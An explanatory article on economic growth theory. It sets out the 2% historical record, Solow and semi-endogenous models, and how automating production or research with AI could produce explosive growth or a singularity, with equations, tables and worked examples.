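# Economic growth far outside the historical range: the models, the evidence, and why economists rarely study it

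## Growth rates and the standard growth models

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure output as gross domestic product (GDP), correct it for inflation, and divide it by population to get income per person. In the richest countries, income per person has risen by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through two world wars, a depression and several waves of new technology. Some of the models economists use to explain this 2% growth also imply very different rates under other conditions. Growth would climb to 30% a year or more in some of these models if machines could do all human work, and would fall towards zero in others if the population stopped growing or shrank.

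### The 2% record

Economists usually use the United States to represent the "frontier", the group of countries with the most advanced technology. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2015) put American GDP per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014 (in 2009 dollars), a nearly 17-fold rise. It grew by an average of 2.03% a year from 1870 to 2007. The rate varied modestly over shorter periods, averaging 1.76% from 1870 to 1929, 2.50% from 1950 to 1973, and 1.82% over the next two decades. The Great Depression cut income per person by nearly a fifth in four years, but by 1939 the economy was already passing its previous peak.

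Economists call such a regularity a stylised fact, meaning a pattern solid enough to build models on even though no single year fits it exactly. The evidence for this one comes largely from one country, and England and Western Europe follow the line less closely. The pattern is also recent. According to Jones, income per person in Western Europe and the United States together grew by only 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820.

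It is hard to see from an annual percentage how fast growth compounds. Income doubles every 35 years at 2% a year and every 2.6 years at 30%. After 25 years, it is about 64% higher at 2% growth, and roughly 700 times its starting level at 30%.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Tom Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times the current rate of around 3%. World output grows a little faster than frontier income per person because the population is growing and poorer countries are catching up.

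*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Ege Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter test, requiring output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Suppose a war halves world output and rebuilding restores it the following year. That is 100% growth in a year, well above Davidson's threshold, but it doesn't meet the stricter test because output has only returned to its earlier level. The two definitions coincide when the world economy has not shrunk.

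### Why more capital is not enough

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several regularities that a growth theory should reproduce. Output per worker and capital per worker grow at steady rates (capital being machines, buildings and other equipment). The return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the division of income between capital and labour show no trend. Kaldor presented no data, so Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, checked the list against American and British figures since the Second World War. It held up as a first approximation, but growth per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, labour's share of American income has fallen since 1990, and the British capital-output ratio has drifted up, mostly because houses became so expensive.

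The model that reproduces Kaldor's facts most simply is the one Robert Solow published in 1956. Its production function, the equation that turns inputs into output, is commonly written

Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology, which here works by making each worker count for more. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and equals capital's share of income, about one third. Each year a fraction s of output goes into new capital and a fraction δ of the old capital wears out:

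dK/dt = sY − δK

If workers and technology stay fixed and α is one third, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26%, because the same workers are spread over twice the equipment. Investment also rises by 26%, but wear and tear doubles. As machines accumulate, all investment eventually goes to replacing worn-out ones, and both capital and output stop growing.

If technology improves at a constant rate g and the workforce grows at a constant rate n, the economy settles on a balanced growth path. Capital and output grow at n + g, output per person grows at g, and the ratio of capital to output stays at s/(n + g + δ), where s is the share of output saved and δ is the depreciation rate. All of Kaldor's facts hold on this path. If the economy saves 24% of output, the workforce grows at 1%, technology improves at 2% and capital depreciates at 5%, the capital-output ratio is 3, close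 to the American figure.

In the older models of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, each unit of output required a fixed amount of capital, so a country with spare workers could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. Solow (1987) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, that he had found this implausible. In Solow's model, raising this economy's saving rate from 24% to 32% lifts the capital-output ratio from 3 to 4. Output per person on the balanced path equals A(K/Y)^(α/(1−α)), so it ends up about 15% higher than it would have been. Half of that gain arrives within about 13 years. Growth eventually returns to 2%, because the permanent rate depends on technology alone.

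Output per hour in the United States doubled between 1909 and 1949, and Solow calculated that growth in capital per hour explained only about an eighth of the increase. He attributed the rest to "technical change in the broadest sense". Economists now call this residual, the growth left after counting the growth of capital and labour, total factor productivity (TFP).

### Where technology comes from

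In Solow's model, A rises at a rate set outside the model, which leaves the main cause of growth unexplained. Later theorists tried to explain it within the model. They started from the fact that ideas are non-rival, which means that any number of people can use the same idea at once. *The New Kaldor Facts* (Jones and Romer, 2010) gives an example from carpentry. A measuring tape can be used on only one building site at a time, but every carpenter in the world can use the 3–4–5 triangle to mark out a right angle. Because ideas are non-rival, a country can double output with existing technology by building a second copy of every factory and hiring a second set of workers, without having to invent anything again. If it also improves the technology, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

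How quickly do new ideas arrive? The equation that answers this is the idea production function, and a common version is

(dA/dt)/A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

On the left is the growth rate of technology. R is the amount of research effort, for instance the number of researchers; θ is a constant; and λ, usually between 0 and 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research, or how much harder each further percentage improvement becomes as technology advances. (Notation differs from paper to paper. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) use φ for 1 − β, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu use φ for β itself.)

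Take β = 3, close to one prominent estimate for the American economy, and λ = 1. Once technology has doubled, the same research staff produces only an eighth of the growth rate it produced before, so holding the rate steady requires eight times as many researchers. In general, steady growth requires research effort to rise at a steady rate, and the two rates obey

growth of technology = λ × (growth of research effort) / β

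With these numbers, a research workforce growing by 6% a year yields 2% growth. A country can sustain that for a long time by moving people from other jobs into research, but researchers cannot outnumber the population, so in the long run the research workforce can grow only as fast as the population. Models with this property are called semi-endogenous growth models. They are "endogenous" because research inside the model produces the technology, and "semi" because lasting growth still depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

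The sign of β determines how growth behaves when the number of researchers is constant. If β were zero, growth would be constant indefinitely. If it were negative, each discovery would make the next proportional gain easier, and growth would keep accelerating. Trammell and Korinek rule out both cases for the past because the number of researchers has grown enormously while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined. Their argument is persuasive for human research over roughly the last century, but it doesn't settle what would happen if output could buy research effort directly, without waiting for more people.

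### Steady and accelerating growth

Growth is accelerating when its percentage rate rises over time, as it did from 0.15% before 1820 to 2% afterwards. Steady growth of 30% would be extraordinary but not accelerating. Two short equations show the difference.

Let x be the size of an economy, starting at 1, and let dx/dt = x. The economy adds an amount proportional to its size, so its percentage growth rate is constant and it doubles every 0.69 units of time. Now let dx/dt = x² instead. The growth rate is now x, so it rises as the economy grows. The economy reaches size 2 at time 0.5, 4 at 0.75 and 8 at 0.875, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

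A singularity is a date on which output in a model becomes infinite. Nobody in this literature expects infinite output. Trammell and Korinek treat such a path as one a real economy might follow for a time, until land, energy or some other limit that had not mattered before began to constrain it. Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. If an economy grows by 2% this year, 3% next year, 4% the year after and so on, its output is still finite on every date.

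The squared equation can arise from a simple economic model. Suppose output depends on capital alone, Y = K^α, and the economy invests all its output. With α below 1, the range Solow assumed, the growth rate falls over time. If x is capital, α equal to 1 gives dx/dt = x, and α equal to 2 gives dx/dt = x². Economists call an input accumulable if output can buy more of it. The growth pattern depends on whether doubling every accumulable input less than doubles output, exactly doubles it, or more than doubles it. Machines are accumulable, but workers in modern rich countries are not, because people there have not responded to higher income by having more children.

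### When one task holds back another

Solow's formula also makes an assumption about how easily capital can replace labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the quantity used relative to the other rises by σ%. For left and right shoes, σ is zero, and extra left shoes are worthless without matching right ones. When σ is very large, buyers choose whichever input is cheaper.

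A hypothetical building firm has two equally important tasks, drawing plans and laying bricks. The amount of each task and the firm's output all start at 1. Software then multiplies the supply of plans while bricklaying stays the same. A standard formula for output is Y = [½P^ρ + ½B^ρ]^(1/ρ), where P is plans, B is bricklaying, σ is the elasticity of substitution between them, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is 1, output is the square root of P × B.

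| σ between plans and bricklaying | Output with 100 times the plans | Output with 10,000 times the plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

With σ at 0.5, output can at most double, no matter how plentiful plans become, because bricklaying is a weak link, an essential task that limits total output. With σ above 1, production depends more and more on the plentiful task alone. Much of the disagreement about automation is over which row of this table describes the economy.

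Solow's formula is the middle row, σ = 1, applied to capital and labour. In a later version of their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put today's σ between capital and labour at no more than 1. If it is below 1, adding machines raises output even less than in Solow's model. Output per person levels off at a ceiling set by labour and the technology that augments it.

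### Level effects and growth effects

The extra saving in the Solow example produced a level effect, a one-time rise in income after which growth returns to its old rate. The 15% gain equals about seven years of ordinary growth. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate, so its effect on income compounds. Raising growth from 2% to 3% leaves income 63% higher after fifty years than it would otherwise have been, and more than two and a half times as high after a century.

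Level effects and growth effects are easy to confuse while a change is under way, because an economy moving to a higher level grows faster until it gets there. A large enough level effect that arrived quickly would count as explosive growth. If automation raised world output by half in a single year and growth then returned to normal, that year would pass the 130% test. Erdil and Besiroglu include a possibly temporary surge like this among their arguments for explosive growth.

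The distinction also matters for general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and lead to further inventions, as steam, electricity and computing did. Electric motors, for example, led manufacturers to new products and new ways of organising a factory, so the gains continued long after the first motors were installed. In an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones observes that even these technologies apparently did not change the long-run American growth rate. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, offered one explanation: ideas get harder to find, so each great invention may only have kept growth from falling below 2%.

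Growth models can produce growth below or above the historical range. In the idea production function, if β is above zero, growth fades once research effort stops increasing, as it eventually must if the population stops growing and nothing replaces human researchers. Growth could rise above the historical range if machines can replace workers in production, research or both, because the economy could then use its output to build more of the input that has always been scarce. Davidson worked through models of both kinds and judged stagnation "highly plausible" this century and explosive growth plausible but far from certain.

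## Models in which machines replace labour in production

In Solow's model, extra machines add less and less to output because they share the same workers. If machines could do the workers' jobs too, a company could buy a workforce as it now buys equipment. Doubling both its factories and its machine workers would double its output with existing technology, and it could reinvest part of the extra output in more of both. Growth could therefore rise sharply without new science.

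The capital stock, which now includes the machine workers, grows at the rate

growth of capital = s × (Y/K) − δ

which is Solow's investment equation divided by K. In his model, output per unit of capital, Y/K, falls as machines accumulate. When machines do every task, it stays the same however many machines there are, and capital and output both keep growing at a constant rate. With 5% depreciation, the rates are:

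| Output per unit of capital | Growth with 20% saving | Growth with 40% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3% | 11% |
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 2 | 35% | 75% |

The American economy's annual output is worth about a third of its capital. Unless people save far more than they do now, growth becomes explosive only if machine workers make that ratio several times higher. Whether they do depends on how much a machine worker produces relative to what it costs to build.

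### When a machine is worth buying

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that save labour but require more capital. In his model, production consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, but machines can do only those for which someone has invented one. A firm switches to the machine only if it costs less than the worker. Suppose a machine costs $200,000, and interest and wear come to 15% a year, or $30,000. A firm would buy it to replace a worker paid $40,000 a year, but not one paid $10,000. Zeira used this to explain why only highly productive countries adopt such inventions, and why the income gap between rich and poor countries is so large and persistent.

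Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, point out that automation can lead to more automation. Workers in the remaining tasks have more capital to work with, so their wages rise, and higher wages make further machines worth buying. They also note that the 1998 model conflicts with the historical record in two ways. Labour's share of income goes to zero in the long run, and the model does not allow total factor productivity to grow. They fix both problems by having the economy continually create new tasks for people.

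This has happened throughout the industrial era. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek doubt that it can go on forever, because people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that matched all of them could also do any new task. They add that machines need not become cheaper to replace people. If a robot that can do any job costs ten times too much today, and wages grow by 2% a year while its price stays fixed, it will be worth buying in about 116 years.

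### How fast output would grow

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) compares growth before and after machines become able to replace people. World output in the model grows by 4.3% a year before the change, doubling every 16 years, and at a continuous rate of 45% a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. If people keep a fifth of labour's original role, doubling takes 27 months.

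Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, and nearly all of the 45% comes from that assumption. If computer prices stay constant, his formula gives growth of only about 4% after machines replace labour. That rate is so low because he also assumed, to be conservative, that doubling every input less than doubles output. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, growth accelerates without limit if machines take over just 4% of labour's role. The model shows that very fast growth is possible, but it is a poor guide to the rate because its results depend so heavily on these assumptions.

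Trammell and Korinek use the more common assumption that doubling all inputs doubles output. When machines are perfect substitutes for people, output is

Y = AK + BL

where L is the fixed number of human workers, B is the output of each, and A is output per unit of capital, or roughly how many new machines one machine can build in a year. If A is constant, growth approaches sA − δ, as in the table. If A rises, growth accelerates, and the robots might double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. They conclude that automating production alone, with people still doing all the research, would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Even with land in fixed supply and earning 5% of income, steady growth would be more than ten times as fast as without automation. The result fails if people save almost nothing or if machines take very long to build their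 own replacements.

How quickly machines could reproduce themselves depends on cost, and Erdil and Besiroglu made a rough estimate as part of their case for explosive growth. They offer three arguments. In one, machines do research as well as production. On a standard estimate of how hard ideas are to find, growth would then accelerate as long as doubling the stock of machines raised output by more than about 60%. Another argument relies on a short burst of automation. The third assumes no technical progress, only digital workers that are cheap to build.

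For this third argument, they assume that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Hardware that matched it would cost about $15,000 at the prices of the time. An economy that saved 20% of its output would then grow by 30% a year, which implies about 1.5 units of output per unit of capital. If machines wore out at around 30% a year, the economy would have to save about 40% of its output to grow that fast, as some East Asian countries have done.

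The estimate of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, a digital worker would cost $150,000. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth unlikely at that price, for which their formula gives growth of about 6% before depreciation. Yet at 15% a year for interest and wear, the machine would cost $22,500 a year, less than most full-time American workers earn. Machines could therefore be cheap enough to take most jobs and still too expensive to produce explosive growth. The $15,000 estimate also leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot alone costs around $100,000. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall tenfold in less than a decade.

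### The path to full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI that can perform all the tasks people can. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and machines take on harder tasks as computing improves. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so a shortage of one task limits how much the others add to output.

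In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take on 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, so people always have some tasks left, and output grows by about 2% a year. In two other scenarios, machines can do every task after 20 years in one and 5 in the other. Growth eventually settles at 18% a year in both, which is nine times the familiar rate but below the threshold for explosive growth.

The 18% growth rate also depends on a very high saving rate. Korinek and Suh set output per unit of capital at 0.5 and depreciation at 10%. Capital earns such a high return in their model that households save 56% of output, which gives growth of 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18. If households saved 20%, all investment would go to replacing worn-out machines and growth would be zero. Nobody knows how people would respond to such high returns. Trammell and Korinek note that a higher interest rate can either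 raise or lower saving. Automation would also shift income from people who live on wages to people who live on capital, who currently save more.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth might pass 30% in a short burst even if people kept some of the work. Suppose machines do 90% of tasks in almost unlimited quantity and everyone moves to the other 10%, so each remaining task gets ten times as many people. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output equals 1 divided by the average of 1/x across all tasks, where x is the input to a task. This average starts at 1. After automation, the automated tasks add almost nothing to it and the others add 0.1 × 1/10, so the average falls to 0.01 and output rises a hundredfold.

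A hundredfold rise in output over 17 years is 31% growth a year, but over 50 years it is less than 10%. Such a rise also requires a vast number of machines. If machines added only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American workforce. They regard the argument for a hundredfold rise as the least robust of their three, and it depends on the most generous assumption about the supply of machines.

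### Growth from computing power and from data

In the models so far, a machine worker is a general piece of capital. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, instead makes computing power the scarce input. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and moving goods are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. As computing power grows, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power.

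Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. According to estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite, the stock of computing power in Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If all computing power grew that fast in Restrepo's model, output would eventually more than double every year. But information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American GDP, so spending on chips has been able to grow much faster than the economy. Once computing was most of the economy, the money for more of it would have to come out of total saving, and the equation at the start of this section would apply again. Restrepo finds no singularity even when machines also do the research, but only because he assumes that computing power grows at a steady rate.

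In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) do get a singularity. In their model, work produces data, which makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take on new ones. With a fixed stock of capital, automation is slow in the long run, and the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time. If that share shrank in proportion to 1/time, for example, and took 20 years to reach 10%, it would take 200 years to reach 1%.

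Growth is very different when output can also buy more machines. In a simplified version of the model, output per unit of capital is proportional to D^η, where D is the stock of data and η is above zero. Each unit of output adds to the data and, through saving, to capital. Ignoring depreciation, data and capital end up growing in proportion, so

dK/dt ∝ K^(1+η)

When η = 1, this is the squared equation, dx/dt = x². A smaller η only delays the singularity. Farboodi and colleagues find the same outcome in their full model, even when the returns to data diminish steeply and capital wears out quickly.

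This depends on data never becoming less useful and on machines improving without limit as data accumulate. Both assumptions are doubtful for many jobs. Recordings of how clerks process a form are of little use once the form changes, and they cannot improve a machine that already fills it in perfectly. If machines stopped improving, output per unit of capital would level off. Growth could still be fast, but it would no longer accelerate.

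### What happens to wages

Labour's share of income goes to zero in nearly all of these models once machines can do everything. Trammell and Korinek describe one exception, in which robots build more robots without human help but the elasticity of substitution between people and machines in consumer goods production is exactly 1. If capital's share in consumer goods production is one third and capital grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10% a year and labour keeps the other two thirds. They set this case aside because it requires that exact elasticity.

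Labour's share of output can shrink without pay falling. If wages stood still while output grew by 30% a year, labour's share would halve every 2.6 years. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once investment catches up with the larger workforce. If their skills differ even slightly, the two groups gain by specialising, and the existing workers' total pay rises. But wages can fall if better robots make it profitable to move equipment away from human workers and into robot-only production. In Hanson's model, wages rise for a long time while computers do few jobs, and later fall as fast as computer prices. People could still grow richer through the capital they own.

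Korinek and Suh treat wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. Automation pushes people into fewer tasks, while investment in machines makes the remaining human work more valuable. In their calibration, if some tasks always remain for people, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines replace people in 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. At more than 18% a year, investment cannot keep up and wages stagnate at a low level. Full automation lowers wages to that same level, almost two thirds below where they started, whatever the saving rate. If a rapid wave of automation leaves a long tail of human tasks, wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year.

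Restrepo seems more optimistic. In his model, no worker earns more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them, but total wages are at least as high as before AGI. He argues that workers could otherwise set up a zone without AGI and carry on as before. But his proof starts from an economy with no computing power, in which people do all the work unaided. Korinek and Suh's workers start out with plenty of machinery and lose the advantage of being scarce. In their model too, the wage after full automation equals what people would earn with no machines. Restrepo's result is therefore compatible with a steep fall from today's wages.

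Demand for work done by humans could keep wages higher. Hanson finds that if people keep spending a fixed share of income on services that only humans can provide, wages rise with total output. Korinek and Suh get a similar result when society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Scarce land could push wages down. Restrepo concedes that a zone without AGI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy. Trammell and Korinek find that wages fall towards zero when land is scarce and robots are perfect substitutes for people.

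## Models in which machines do the research

In most of the models above, machines make goods while people still do the research. If machines also did the research, better technology would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more machine researchers, who would improve technology further. Davidson's 2021 report based much of its case for explosive growth on this loop. Higher output once led to more inventors by supporting a larger population, and machine researchers would restore that link between output and the number of researchers.

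Diminishing returns to research weaken the loop. Suppose that machines do all the research, that their number rises in proportion to output, and that output rises in proportion to technology. When technology doubles, the number of researchers doubles too, but each one's contribution to the growth rate shrinks by a factor of 2^β. If β is 0.5, each contribution falls by 29%, so twice as many researchers raise the growth rate by 41%. If β is 1, the two effects cancel and the growth rate stays constant. If β is 3, the growth rate falls to a quarter of what it was.

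Investment makes the loop somewhat stronger, because better technology leads firms to build more capital. If capital earns 40% of income, doubling technology eventually multiplies output by about 3.2, and growth accelerates as long as β is below 1.67.

### How fast research gets harder

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They found that it fell sharply across a range of industries, products and firms while research effort rose. The number of researchers has multiplied while productivity growth has moved up and down by small amounts, so the same growth must now take far more researchers (Conversable Economist, 2020).

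The working paper's best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips has fallen by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an article on the paper.

Research productivity in chip design fell quickly over time, but only slightly relative to how much the chips improved. A doubling every two years is continuous growth of about 35% a year, so research productivity fell by only about 0.2% for each 1% improvement in the chips, which makes β about 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, where technology improved much more slowly, the estimate of β is about 3.1. Van Reenen (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a research brief on the same work,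 suggested that productivity in chip research may have fallen so quickly because the industry was expanding its research so quickly.

| Field | β | Researchers needed to keep growth steady after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 0.2 | 1.15 times as many |
| AI software (disputed) | about 1 | 2 times as many |
| Whole economy | 3.1 | 8.6 times as many |

All three values assume that λ is 1, meaning that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Past growth rates give only the ratio of λ to β. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ and β are both lower, but their ratio, which determines whether the loop accelerates, is the same.

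The value of β for software is the least certain. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency, which rises as programs need less computing power for the same result. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts β below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several published estimates. With λ set to 1, the central estimates convert to a β of about 1.2 for chess programs and 0.53 for language models.

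Tadepalli's own central estimate is 0.93. AI programs have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. This calculation counts only people as research effort, but the companies' computing power also grew rapidly. If larger experiments produced some of the progress, extra researchers alone would achieve less than the estimate implies.

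### Partial and full automation of research

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide research into tasks and ask what happens as machines take them over. They mostly assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the tasks left to people limit how much research gets done overall. If machines take over some research tasks and then no more, the level of technology rises but its long-run growth rate stays the same.

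Continuing automation can make growth permanently faster. Suppose machines take over 1% of the remaining human research tasks every year. A fixed number of researchers then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. With an elasticity of 0.5 and β at 3.1, this automation adds about 0.65 percentage points to annual growth, according to Aghion and colleagues' formula. If machines take over 10% of the remaining tasks each year, it adds about 6.5 points. In both cases the growth rate is steady.

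Full automation of research can produce a singularity. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, people alone make the goods, machines do all the research, and savings out of output pay for the machines. Growth then accelerates to a singularity if β is below 1. The estimate for the whole economy is 3.1, which is too high for a singularity. Aghion and colleagues call a singularity a "Type II" explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, growth accelerates without limit but never reaches a singularity.

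They also show that a singularity does not require full automation if the elasticity between tasks is exactly 1. Let a be the share of goods production that machines do and f their share of research. If a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% with the same inputs, growth accelerates to a singularity when

f / ((1 − a)β) > 1

If machines do half of each kind of work, the left side is 2 when β is 0.5 but only 0.32 when β is 3.1. At the higher β, even fully automated research would produce a singularity only if machines also did more than about two thirds of the work of producing goods.

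If the elasticity of substitution were above 1, capital could replace researchers so easily that growth would explode without any further automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to think the elasticity is below 1. They conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

### Two feedback loops

Aghion and colleagues used a single β for all research. But machine researchers consist of computer hardware and software, which have improved far more easily than technology in general. AI companies are also automating their own research first. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

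Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, therefore give each kind of research its own β and let progress in one help the others. Their model has a technological loop, in which better software and hardware directly improve the machines that do research. It also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more machines. In the simplest version, growth accelerates if

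fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that machines do: fY in producing goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in research on all other technology. The three βs measure how quickly each kind of research gets harder, and 1 − α is labour's share of income.

To see where the terms come from, suppose the amount of work that machines can do rises by 1%. Effort in software research rises by fS%, which eventually improves software by fS/βS%. Hardware improves by fH/βH% in the same way. Other technology improves by fA/βA%, and once firms have invested in response, output rises by that amount divided by 1 − α. Machines working in production raise output by a further fY%. If the economy spends a constant share of output on computers, it buys 1% more of them for every 1% rise in output.

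The four terms add up to the further rise in machine work that follows from the original 1%. If that sum is more than 1%, each round of improvement is larger than the last, but if it is less, the rounds shrink and the process fades.

With labour's share at 0.6 and the values of β in the table above, the condition becomes

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.54fA > 1

| Where machines take over tasks | Share of tasks needed to reach the threshold |
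|---|---|
| Every sector equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | 100% |
| Production of goods and services alone | 100% |
| All other research alone | Not reached (the sum is 0.54 at 100%) |

Davidson and colleagues call growth explosive when its rate rises over time, whether or not it exceeds 30% a year. Full automation of production alone gives a sum of 1, which is exactly the threshold, so growth is steady, as in the models with machine workers but no machine researchers. The rate could still be far above 30%.

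Hardware research matters so much here because its β is only 0.2. That estimate covers decades when chipmakers could keep shrinking transistors. If physical limits doubled β to 0.4, machines would have to do 40% of hardware research instead of 20% to reach the threshold by themselves.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. Assuming that machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, the model reached a singularity within six years. In the condition above, those shares contribute a total of about 1.33. Fully automated software research contributes 1, and hardware research contributes 0.25 even though people still do 95% of it. The simulation takes this automation as given, so it does not forecast when growth will explode.

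A higher β for software could reverse the result. With β at 1.2, the central estimate from chess, the sum is still 1.16. The sum falls below 1 when β exceeds about 1.5, and the uncertainty range of the chess estimate extends to almost 1.9. If only software research were automated, any β above 1 would prevent acceleration.

### Bottlenecks in research

This form of the condition leaves out weak links. It effectively sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so ever more computing in 13% of tasks can make up for a fixed number of people in the other 87%. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited computing in the same 13% would raise the total amount of work done by at most a third, even if everyone moved to the remaining tasks, so the economy could not come close to a singularity.

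Davidson and colleagues reply that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples the most that people and machines can do together, so the limit keeps rising as automation continues. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant share of the remaining research tasks each year, and growth is steady. If machines instead take over a constant share each time the level of technology doubles, automation speeds up as technology improves, and growth can accelerate.

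Tadepalli calculates how fast automation must be in software research, with the number of people and chips held fixed. If β is 1 and the elasticity is 0.5, each doubling of the technology must automate more than 29% of the tasks that still need people. Machines must also become efficient enough at the tasks they already do, because the same chips have to cover more and more work. Faster automation cannot make up for too little gain in efficiency, or the reverse. The simpler models allow this trade-off, and imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the best AI researcher.

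To estimate how quickly machines are taking over tasks, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets machines take over about 60% of the remaining human work in AI research. When Tadepalli removes the part of the trend due to more computing power, automation is about 3.5 times as fast as the economic model requires for acceleration. Efficiency is improving at only 1.07 times the required rate.

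Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary these estimates over plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The estimate of how fast machines take over tasks is probably the weaker of the two, because it rests on 96 test tasks and assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for a machine. Research often involves vague goals and results that nobody can score quickly, and some of it may stay hard for machines long after they can complete week-long programming projects.

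Computing power for experiments could be another bottleneck. A company with a million machine researchers but no additional chips might produce many ideas that it cannot test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and computing from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is about 2.6, which means that researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing.

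Whitfill and Wu got the opposite answer when they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Under that assumption, the cost of a full-scale experiment rises faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. This elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Software alone could then produce an explosion only if each discovery made the next one easier, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

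The data cannot settle which version is right. They include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments almost constant, so the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Even if experiments are the bottleneck, the economic loop could relieve it by funding more chips, though only as fast as companies can build chip factories.

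### From a threshold to a date

Davidson and colleagues' condition shows whether growth would eventually accelerate, but not how long a round of improvement takes. Hardware research has by far the greatest weight in that condition, yet it can have some of the slowest feedback. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, estimates that a round could take decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months for a better way of training AI models, and seconds for a change to the software around a finished model. The quickest changes affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves.

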